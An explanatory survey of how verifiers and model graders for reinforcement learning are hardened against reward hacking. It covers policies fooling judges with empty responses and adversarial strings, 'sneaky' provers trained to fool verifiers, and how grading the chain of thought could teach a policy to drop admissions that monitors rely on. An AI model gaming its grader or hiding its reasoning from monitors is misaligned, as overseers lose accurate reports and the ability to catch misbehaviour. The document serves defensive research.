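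The reliability of model graders depends on what they have to decide. On the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the human verdict of correct or incorrect 90.8% of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where graders marked real students' solutions, no model gave exactly the expert's mark more than 38% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was badly wrong on 41% of solutions. The two results are compatible, because students make different mistakes from models and a mark is harder to match than a yes or no. Together they suggest that model graders are less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is than at deciding whether a model's proof is valid.

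## How are answer verifiers trained to reject empty and adversarial responses?

Developers add worthless responses to a verifier's training examples and label them as wrong. Verifiers trained this way reject nearly all the opening phrases and symbols that fool other models, usually without rejecting more correct answers. They still accept some coherent but wrong mathematics, and researchers can find new strings that fool them.

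### Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues built a verifier called Master-RM to resist the kind of empty response they had discovered. The recipe has three steps:

1. Take 160,000 graded examples from an earlier project. Each one contains a question, a reference answer, a response by Qwen2.5-7B and a verdict by Qwen2.5-72B.
2. Pick 20,000 of the questions at random, have GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and keep only the first sentence of each solution. Label all these sentences NO.
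3. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples, going through them once.

For Ali's problem, such a first sentence might be "To find how much money Ali has, we first need to work out half of Leila's money." This is a sensible start but contains no answer. One of the real sentences lists the three statistics that a question about donations asks for but gives none of their values.

The fine-tuning itself is ordinary. For each example, the training program minimises

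−log P(y | q, a\*, o)

where y is the given verdict, YES or NO. The loss is small when the verifier gives that verdict a high probability.

Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts can still be used for training, even though it accepts two thirds of empty responses. The 160,000 responses it judged were a model's attempts to answer, and it agrees closely with people on responses of that kind.

The table compares Master-RM with Multi-sub RM, an existing verifier that started from the same 7B model and learned from the 160,000 examples alone.

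| | Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM 7B | Master-RM 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty responses accepted, average | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Empty responses accepted, worst case | 31.0% | 11.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 89.05% | 95.00% | 94.45% | 95.15% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 80.2% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.8% |

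The answers in VerifyBench are numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice options and short texts. Master-RM's scores on this benchmark show that training on extra examples labeled NO didn't make the verifier reject everything.

### Why does it reject openers it never saw?

None of the ten test responses appeared in the 20,000 added examples, yet Master-RM rejects almost all of them. Zhao and colleagues don't test why, but one plausible reason is the variety of the added sentences. They mention donations, insurance premiums, sets and factors, but they all lack an answer, so a verifier can't learn to reject them all by memorising a few phrases.

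The published 7B Master-RM does not appear to have learned to reject answers just for being short. In a later test, Li and colleagues gave it correct answers with little or no working, and it accepted 99.75% of them.

The 160,000 ordinary examples also account for much of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, which was trained without the cut solutions, accepts only 1.1% of the empty responses. Part of its lead over the original Qwen2.5-7B could come from its prompt, which instructs it to treat an incomplete solution as incorrect. Nearly all of Master-RM's further improvement is on NaturalReasoning, the set of open-ended questions, where its average acceptance rate is 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for Multi-sub RM. Multi-sub RM's rate was already 0.1% or lower on the three mathematical sets.

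The difference also shrinks on strings that neither verifier was built to resist. Li and colleagues used an automated search to collect several hundred other strings that judges wrongly accept, then counted the questions on which at least one of them worked:

| Questions with at least one success | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-sub RM | 2.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
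| Master-RM 7B | 2.3% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 2.3% |

The two are almost equal, so the cut solutions seem to protect mainly against openers and similar responses. Both verifiers are still far more robust than the general-purpose models in the same test, most of which failed on over 90% of questions.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study markers late in a response, such as a claim to have checked the result. Li and colleagues added their strings to the end of short wrong answers, and Master-RM accepted none of those answers on 200 questions. But the answers were short and the strings weren't claims of checking, so it isn't known how Master-RM handles a long wrong solution that ends with "I have verified this result."

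### Hardening a judge, then training against it

Li and colleagues went further than a fixed test. In a study first released in December 2025 and since accepted at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, they fine-tuned judges on the strings they had found and then trained policies against them. They call this *hardening*. Each judge learned from 10,000 examples:

- Half have the label YES. They give the reference answer, usually after a short lead-in, as in "Therefore, 71".
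- A sixth have the label NO and contain only one of the strings.
- Another sixth have the label NO and give the answer to a different question, as in "Therefore, 218".
- The last sixth have the label NO and place one of the strings inside a plausible solution.

The examples draw on only about 1,320 distinct questions. Training takes little compute because it uses LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the judge unchanged.

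In the main experiment, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy with half a billion parameters on 500 MATH problems. The judge was either the original Qwen3-30B or a hardened version of it. They ran the experiment with ten random seeds for each judge, and the policy wrote 8,000 responses per run.

| MATH, ten runs with each judge | Original judge | Hardened judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positives per run, mean | 655 | 42 |
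| False positives per run, median | 168 | 40 |
| Runs with 200 or more false positives | 5 | 0 |
| Accepted responses that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| All responses that were right | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Runs that ended in very short responses | 5 | 2 |

The mean exaggerates the typical improvement because a few runs with the original judge produced far more false positives than the others. The median still fell by three quarters. On GSM8K, it fell from 86 to 17, and the worst run with the original judge had 5,629 false positives among 8,000 responses.

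In one run that collapsed with the original judge, the policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps, and then its responses became shorter. By step 167 it was repeating a programming term dozens of times, and from step 169 it wrote nothing. The judge accepted both the gibberish and the empty responses. Over all 20 runs with the original judge, 88% of the false positives were empty responses.

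Hardening the judge cut false positives on empty responses from 11,594 to 74. Li and colleagues say this improvement extends beyond the strings used in training. Like Master-RM, the judge may have learned that a response without an answer is wrong.

Training can fail even with a robust judge. Two of the ten hardened MATH runs ended in very short responses, although the judge rarely rewarded them wrongly. If the judge rejects every response in a group, the policy learns nothing from that group under GRPO.

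The experiment also used a very small policy. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, so the problem was smaller but still present. Li and colleagues report no runs that pair the larger policy with the hardened judge.

A comparison with General-Verifier shows why it matters to test a verifier in a training run as well. In the fixed test, the strings fooled it on fewer than 4% of questions in every dataset. But when Li and colleagues used it as the grader in training, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the responses were false positives. If a response was cut off before the answer, the verifier came up with an answer in its own reasoning and then accepted the response.

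### What still gets through

The hardened judge still made about 690 false positives over the 20 runs on MATH and GSM8K, but only 74 were empty responses. The other examples that Li and colleagues describe are coherent but wrong mathematics. In one, the policy had to find the sine of 600 degrees. It correctly reduced the angle to 240 degrees but placed it in the fourth quadrant instead of the third, and the judge accepted the solution.

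The judge had the reference answer, so it only had to compare the results. The wrong answers in its training data were short, like "Therefore, 218", so it was probably trained on few long, fluent solutions that reach a wrong answer.

Some of these mistakes may not be real. Li and colleagues counted a response as right if it contained the reference answer or a matching number. A correct answer in different notation could therefore count as a false positive.

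Judges still need training to reject adversarial responses, even if the responses are cleaned up first. Removing special formatting markers left the original Qwen3-30B with a failure rate of about 97%, because ordinary text also fools it. The response "Okay," by itself worked on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset.

### Variety matters more than quantity

Training on more strings can make a judge worse. Li and colleagues hardened Omni-Judge with different selections and tested it on strings found with other families of models:

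| Strings used in training | Questions with at least one success | Right answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.4% | 100% |
| 265, chosen at random each time | 32.3% | 100% |
| The same 265, with nine kinds shown equally often | 10.0% | 100% |
| 50, mostly of two kinds | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10, covering all nine kinds | 4.0% | 100% |
| 5, each of a different kind | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| The 10 that worked most often | 98.2% | 100% |
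| Zhao and colleagues' ten responses | 15.0% | 100% |

Training on ten varied strings protected the judge well, but training on the ten strings that had worked most often left it failing on almost every question. The judge may have learned to recognise the strings it saw most and accept everything else, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Each row for a small selection comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could change with another seed. The pattern also depends on the judge. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on Multi-sub RM with 5, 10, 20 and 50 strings, the failure rate stayed between 0.5% and 1%. They attribute the difference to the strings available for Omni-Judge, which were mostly of a few kinds.

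### Training on a stronger model's verdicts

Other verifiers resist bad responses without training on a special set of empty ones. xVerify, the discriminative verifier, comes in sizes from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as learning to reproduce GPT-4o's judgements. Having GPT-4o grade the examples takes the most resources. After that, xVerify needs little compute to run because it is small and writes no reasoning.

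A larger xVerify isn't clearly better. On VerifierBench, a test that Liu and colleagues built (not to be confused with VerifyBench), the smallest version scored 79.8% and the largest 79.0%, both above GPT-4o's 76.4%. But xVerify depends on its own prompt, and it failed to follow instructions when Liu and colleagues gave it VerifyBench's prompt.

xVerify has also been through a training run, in which its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts from start to finish. That check is less independent than it looks, because xVerify learned from GPT-4o and the two may share mistakes. The policy's rising score on AIME 2024 is better evidence that the rewards were sound.

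### Learning from the errors that verifiers make

CompassVerifier is trained on responses that are hard for other verifiers to grade. Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models, had three Qwen2.5 models grade them, and discarded those on which all three agreed because they were too easy to be useful. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest using several prompts. The responses on which its verdicts agreed became training data, and people labelled about 5,000 of the others, mostly for testing.

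Most of the responses that people labelled were wrong. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that language model judges tend towards false positives.

The annotators also explained their verdicts, and Liu and colleagues sorted these explanations into more than 30 types of error. For example, a response may pick the correct option letter but follow it with the text of a different option, give an unsimplified formula when the question asks for a simplified one, or reach the right answer and then change it to a wrong one after reflecting. Liu and colleagues used these patterns as templates for adversarial training examples. They also added equivalent forms of correct formulas to make the verifier less likely to reject correct work.

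The verifier can output a third verdict, *invalid*, for responses that are cut off, garbled or endlessly repetitive. Liu and colleagues argue that policies are especially likely to exploit these. With all three verdicts in use, the 7B CompassVerifier was right 85.8% of the time on VerifierBench, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4.1.

This is the most labour-intensive of these recipes, because it needs over a million responses and thousands of human explanations. The fine-tuning ran on eight A100 GPUs. Adversarial examples raised the 7B model's accuracy on right-or-wrong verdicts from 84.0% to 86.4%, and adding the formulas raised it to 87.5%. VerifierBench comes from the same pool of responses and the same analysis of errors as the training data, which may favour CompassVerifier. CompassVerifier's lead over xVerify was smaller on VerifyBench-Hard, where its 7B version scored 88.1% and the best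 xVerify model scored 83.2%.

Liu and colleagues also used several verifiers to train Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO:

| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 34.1% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Rules (math-verify) | 63.1% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 80.5% | 17.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, not trained as a verifier | 81.6% | 19.6% | 15.4% |
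| CompassVerifier 7B | 82.2% | 21.2% | 17.3% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 83.3% | 21.2% | 17.2% |

CompassVerifier produced the best policies, but it led an ordinary 32B model used as the verifier by only about two points. None of the policies seems to have collapsed, even with an ordinary model as the verifier. The experiment therefore shows that CompassVerifier gives useful rewards, but not that it would resist a policy that had found an exploit.

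### Updating the verifier during training

When the verifier is fixed, the policy can keep training against it until it finds a weakness. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps training the verifier while the policy trains. It starts with VerifyRM, a discriminative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that is given the reference answer and outputs a score from 0 to 1. The researchers trained it on 58,700 responses for which math-verify and a small language model agreed on the verdict, without any human labelling.

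Each training step then has two parts. First, the policy writes 16 responses to each question, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. Second, the verifier learns from a pair of responses to each question:

- The good response is one of the policy's own that math-verify accepts.
- The bad response is a rewrite of the good one by an assistant model, so that it ends in a wrong answer. Math-verify confirms that the answer is wrong.

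The training program minimises

−log σ(R_good − R_bad)

where R is the verifier's raw score and σ is the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the good response to Ali's problem ends in 71 and scores 2.0, and the rewrite ends in 61 and scores 1.5, the loss is 0.47. If the verifier learns to separate them by 4 points, the loss falls to 0.02.

Hong and colleagues compared this with a fixed VerifyRM and with rules alone. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

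| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rules (math-verify) | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, updated during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(For the fixed verifier with Qwen2.5, the paper gives an average of 38.9%, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.)

With the fixed verifier, the reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 of the Qwen run, while accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed. Like xVerify, VerifyRM is given the reference answer and writes no reasoning, but these properties were not enough to protect it. The xVerify run had another safeguard, since xVerify graded only the responses that the rules had rejected.

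Updating the verifier prevented the collapse, but hardly changed its accuracy on VerifyBench, which stayed near 89.7%.

The case for Cooper over simple rules is weak. It beat math-verify by only half a percentage point with each policy, and it takes more compute because it trains the verifier alongside the policy and uses an assistant model to write bad responses. It also needs math-verify to find good ones, so it works only where rules can already confirm many correct answers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use on other tasks.

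### The cost of rejecting too much

A verifier that rejects more bad responses may also reject more good ones. Hong and colleagues counted both errors on the mathematical part of VerifyBench, which has 549 right and 549 wrong responses:

| | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math-verify | 345 (63%) | 15 (2.7%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 543 (99%) | 58 (10.6%) |

Which verifier is better depends on how often the policy is right. At these rates, 1,000 responses would give the following results:

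| Accepted out of 1,000 | Policy right 20% of the time | Policy right 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math-verify | 126 right, 22 wrong | 503 right, 5 wrong |
| Qwen3-4B | 198 right, 85 wrong | 791 right, 21 wrong |

The more lenient verifier accepts 72 more right responses and 63 more wrong ones from the weaker policy, compared with 288 more right ones and only 16 more wrong ones from the stronger policy. Leniency therefore does less harm as the policy improves, provided the policy doesn't find a wrong response that the verifier reliably accepts.

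The takeover condition, which compares how often the verifier accepts an exploit and honest attempts, shows when strictness is worth its price. If the policy solves a share a of the problems and the verifier accepts a share t of right answers, it accepts honest attempts at a rate of about a·t, ignoring ordinary wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. An exploit that works with probability f then pays if

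a < f / t

Two of the hardened versions of Omni-Judge illustrate the choice. The version trained on five strings has f = 1.3% and t = 83.5%, so an exploit earns more reward than trying to solve the problems only if the policy solves less than about 1.5% of them. The version trained on ten strings has f = 4.0% and t = 100%, so its limit is 4%. The stricter version is safer only for a policy that solves between 1.5% and 4% of the problems. For any better policy, it withholds a sixth of the deserved rewards with no benefit. Both limits are cautious because a question counts toward f if any of 572 strings works. But they are averages, so a policy can still exploit particular questions that it never solves.

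The best results reported in 2026 for these verifiers show almost no such trade-off. The hardened Qwen3-30B failed on 0.4% of questions when Li and colleagues tested it on strings from other model families, and it accepted 99.9% of right answers. Those answers were short, like the ones in its training data, so the acceptance rate could be lower for full solutions.

The protection was also weaker against new strings. When Li and colleagues repeated their search and tested the hardened judge on 3,954 strings that the first search had missed, it failed on 10.3% of questions. Part of the increase may reflect the larger number of strings. They didn't test whether a second round of hardening would lower the rate.

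## Can graders be trained to check the reasoning itself?

Graders can learn to find false steps, at least in mathematics. In the most successful system, a second grader checks whether the faults that the first one reports are real. But a policy trained with such graders earns reward for agreeing with its grader, even when the grader is wrong. Researchers also disagree about whether graders should see a model's chain of thought at all.

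### What does the training require?

A verifier can learn to reject "Solution" because the answer is visibly missing. A derivation with a false step still gives an answer, so the verifier has to find the false step to reject it. In the derivation that gives Ali $60.50, the false step is halving the wrong amount.

To learn to check reasoning, a grader needs examples in which someone has judged the reasoning. The examples with wrong reasoning have to look right, or the grader can learn to reject them by their appearance. The grader's criticisms also have to be checked, because it can give a bad solution the low score it deserves for a false reason. For example, it might correctly reject an answer of $60.50 but claim that "half of 121 isn't 60.50".

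One way to get convincing wrong solutions is to train a model to write them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

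Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, because practice at fooling a small model had made the sneaky prover better at fooling people. The verifier learns only to judge whether a solution is correct, so nothing teaches it to say where a wrong solution fails.

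### A grader for the grader

DeepSeek worked on the criticism itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, using a verifier that has no reference solution. They built the verifier in five steps:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds.
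2. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0.
3. The verifier learns by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then score it. If its score is v and the mathematicians' score is e, its reward is 1 − |v − e|.
4. Mathematicians rated the verifier's criticisms, and a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, learned to predict their ratings. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score.
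5. The verifier trains further with the reward (1 − |v − e|) · m, where m is the meta-verifier's rating, from 0 to 1.

After step 3, the verifier could still earn full reward by inventing a fault, as long as its score was right. Multiplying by m prevents this, because the verifier earns nothing if its criticism is rated 0, however accurate its score is.

The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both these ratings and the training reward, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than writing better criticisms.

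### Paying for accurate self-criticism

The policy starts from the verifier's weights and learns to write proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. After each proof, the policy lists the faults it can find and gives its own score s′. The verifier gives the proof a score s, and the self-assessment gets a rating m for whether its criticism is real. The reward is

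R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

The table gives the reward when m is 1. Inaccurate self-assessments would usually get a lower m, and so less than this.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof is fatally flawed, a response that accurately describes the flaw gets a reward of 0.24, while one that says "I have verified this result and it is correct" gets 0. Training with GRPO can amplify this small difference. If all eight proofs in a group are fatally flawed and only one response accurately describes its flaw, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group would get under an outcome reward.

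The weights also matter, because a policy could write hopeless proofs on purpose and say they are wrong, which earns a reward of 0.24 every time. A policy that makes a real attempt, succeeds with probability p and always says its proof is wrong earns 0.24 + 0.52p on average, so trying earns a higher reward. If the weights were swapped, a policy that couldn't tell its good proofs from its bad ones would earn more by failing on purpose unless more than 76% of its proofs were correct.

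However, s is the verifier's score, which can be wrong. If the verifier accepts a flawed proof as correct, the policy receives 1.00 for rating the proof correct and only 0.76 for reporting the fatal flaw. The reward therefore discourages the policy from reporting errors that the verifier missed.

*Trust, But Verify* (2025) introduced a simpler version of this idea, called RISE. The policy learns to solve problems and grade its own latest solutions at the same time, and is rewarded when its grade matches the ground truth. Its checking improved faster than its problem solving. Versions that didn't practise on their own current solutions were significantly less accurate at checking themselves. Because RISE rewards the grade and not the reasoning behind it, the policy is rewarded for a correct grade even if it invented the reason.

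### Labelling proofs without people

As the policy improves, its errors become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling to keep up. For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent analyses. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out.

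This method needs both the verifier and the meta-verifier. If each analysis has only a 5% chance of finding a certain fault, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is just 4%. But if the verifier also reports a nonexistent fault in 5% of its analyses of valid proofs, only 4% of valid proofs will go through 64 analyses without a false alarm. The meta-verifier has to remove these false alarms.

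Repeated checks don't catch a fault that the verifier never recognises. A proof with such a fault gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept similar proofs. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure.

### Results and successors

For each of the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each proof to check it. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

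| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier. The team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems is less convincing, because the team graded the proofs with its own verifier and had trained the policy to score well on it.

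When the model failed to solve a competition problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof. The self-assessment reward was meant to teach this, but Shao and colleagues report no run without that reward or without the meta-verifier, so the contribution of each is unknown.

Later models have moved further towards graders that write out their judgements. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report that DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own reward model, guided by rubrics. Kimi K3, also from 2026, learns from a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks responses in a tournament. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

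### What is a calibrated reward?

A reward is *calibrated* if its values match how often responses are correct. For example, about 80% of the responses that score 0.8 should be correct.

The formula 1 − |v − e| doesn't train a grader to report such probabilities. Suppose a grader gives a proof a 60% chance of being valid and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. Its expected reward is 0.6 for a score of 1, 0.5 for a score of 0.5 and 0.4 for a score of 0, so it does best by giving a score of 1, as if the proof were certainly valid. The *Brier score* is the average of (r − y)², where r is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. It does encourage honest probabilities, because it is lowest on average when r equals the true chance that the response is correct.

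Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI. It has 26 billion parameters, sees no reference answer and writes no text. Instead, it assigns a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question. They turn these probabilities into a reward in two steps:

1. The judge answers whether the final answer is correct, once with each order of the two options. Averaging the two results removes any preference for the first or second option.
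2. A formula with two fitted numbers corrects the average p: r = σ(1.036 · logit(p) − 0.556). Here logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. An average of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71.

They fitted the two numbers on 1,024 labelled responses by four other models, and then left them unchanged during training. (The paper's summary says that about a hundred labels are enough, but that figure comes from tests on fixed data.)

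They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps, changing only the reward:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge from the same underlying model | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI judge | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

The FuturixAI judge did almost exactly as well as the answer key, and the random reward shows that the gain didn't come from training alone. But the experiment doesn't show that calibration caused the gain. The ordinary judge went through the same correction, no run used an uncorrected reward, and the 1.3-point difference between the judges is within the noise expected from one run per judge. Calibration may also matter less under GRPO than elsewhere, because the advantages don't change if a judge overrates all eight responses to a question by the same amount.

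### Does calibration hold as the policy changes?

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration error by grouping the policy's responses by predicted probability and averaging the gap between prediction and actual accuracy. Over the 25,600 responses in training, the error was 0.074 for the FuturixAI judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the run showed no sign of reward hacking, though it was short.

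This is a mild test, since the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and the policy that learned to fool a verifier with an opening brace had written about 3.7 million responses by the time its reward jumped.

Calibration was worse on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. The judge gave responses an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The two fitted numbers came from responses of mixed difficulty and didn't suit this harder set. After 50 training steps on these problems with only the judge's reward, the policy gained 1.9 points on MATH-500, compared with 3.1 points for training on correct answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

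The same judge can also identify the step containing the first error. To check the flagged steps without human labels, Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed solutions and had the policy continue each one from just before the flagged step and from just after it. If the step is a real error, continuations that keep it should succeed less often.

| Flagged step chosen by | Success from before the step | Success from after it |
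| --- | --- | --- |
| FuturixAI judge | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary judge | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Chance | 9.1% | 9.7% |

The judge evidently finds many real errors. It also gave failed attempts partial credit, up to half a point, based on how much of the solution came before the first error. Adding this credit to answer-key grading on the hard problems made no significant difference (75.7% against 75.3%).

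Partial credit of this kind may be open to an old exploit, in which the policy submits only an opener. An opener contains no error, and if the judge marked it that way, it would earn 0.5, more than the 0.4 or so that an honest attempt at these problems earned on average. The judge might instead count the missing solution as an error. The policy didn't discover this exploit in 50 steps, but a longer run would be a better test.

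### Scores from a model with no extra training

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get finer scores from an existing model without training it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it prints one. If it gives 60% to a score of 4 and 40% to 5, an ordinary judge prints 4, whereas this method takes the weighted average, 4.4. The method also averages over repeated gradings and several criteria.

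In one example, two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its results. The successful agent compared its output with the original query's output on the real database. The other never made that comparison and built a new database instead. Kwok and colleagues graded the pair 100 times:

| Method | Preferred the right attempt | Tied | Preferred the wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
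| Printed score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Averaged score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Averaged score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Averaging turned most of the ties into correct preferences, but it also produced wrong ones. The model had detected the missing check but treated it as a minor difference. A finer scale can reveal that weak preference but can't train the model to treat the check as essential.

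Adding the averaged score to the usual reward for correct answers helped Qwen3-8B reach the same accuracy on MATH in about 10% fewer training steps. The reward still used the answer key, so this doesn't show that the score could replace the key. Kwok and colleagues call their scores better calibrated, but they mainly measure how well the scores separate good attempts from bad ones, not whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success.

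### Should graders see the chain of thought?

The case for grading reasoning is that it can favour a sound derivation over a lucky one, as the Rubric Reward Model did.

The case against training graders to check reasoning is that the policy also learns what its reasoning should look like to score well. That can make the chain of thought less useful to people who monitor models for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says monitoring the chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs, but warns that changes in training could undermine it.

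In an invented example, a policy's chain of thought contains "I can't prove this lemma, so I'll just state it", and its proof then states the lemma as a fact. A grader that reads both gives the response a low score, and GRPO makes every token in the response less likely, including the admission. The policy can then score higher by proving the lemma or by leaving out the admission. Leaving it out is much easier, and it removes the evidence a monitor would need.

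On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for documenting that a reinforcement learning run is safe. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it.

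OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside review published by Redwood Research, examines the evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. But accidental exposure may be less harmful than a reward designed to score the reasoning, so the episode doesn't settle whether deliberate grading is safe.

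DeepSeekMath-V2 suggests a compromise in which the verifier receives the finished proof and the self-assessment, but not the chain of thought that came before them. Grading the proof makes sense because a reader needs it to be clear and correct anyway. A process reward model that scores the chain of thought directly would go against OpenAI's guideline.

The compromise can hide useful evidence from the grader. Judges of web agents recognised fewer real successes when researchers removed the agents' reasoning. The compromise may also protect the chain of thought only partly. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the proof, so a policy that learns to write reassuring proofs could start to reason in the same style. Shao and colleagues don't report whether their model's chain of thought remained useful for monitoring.
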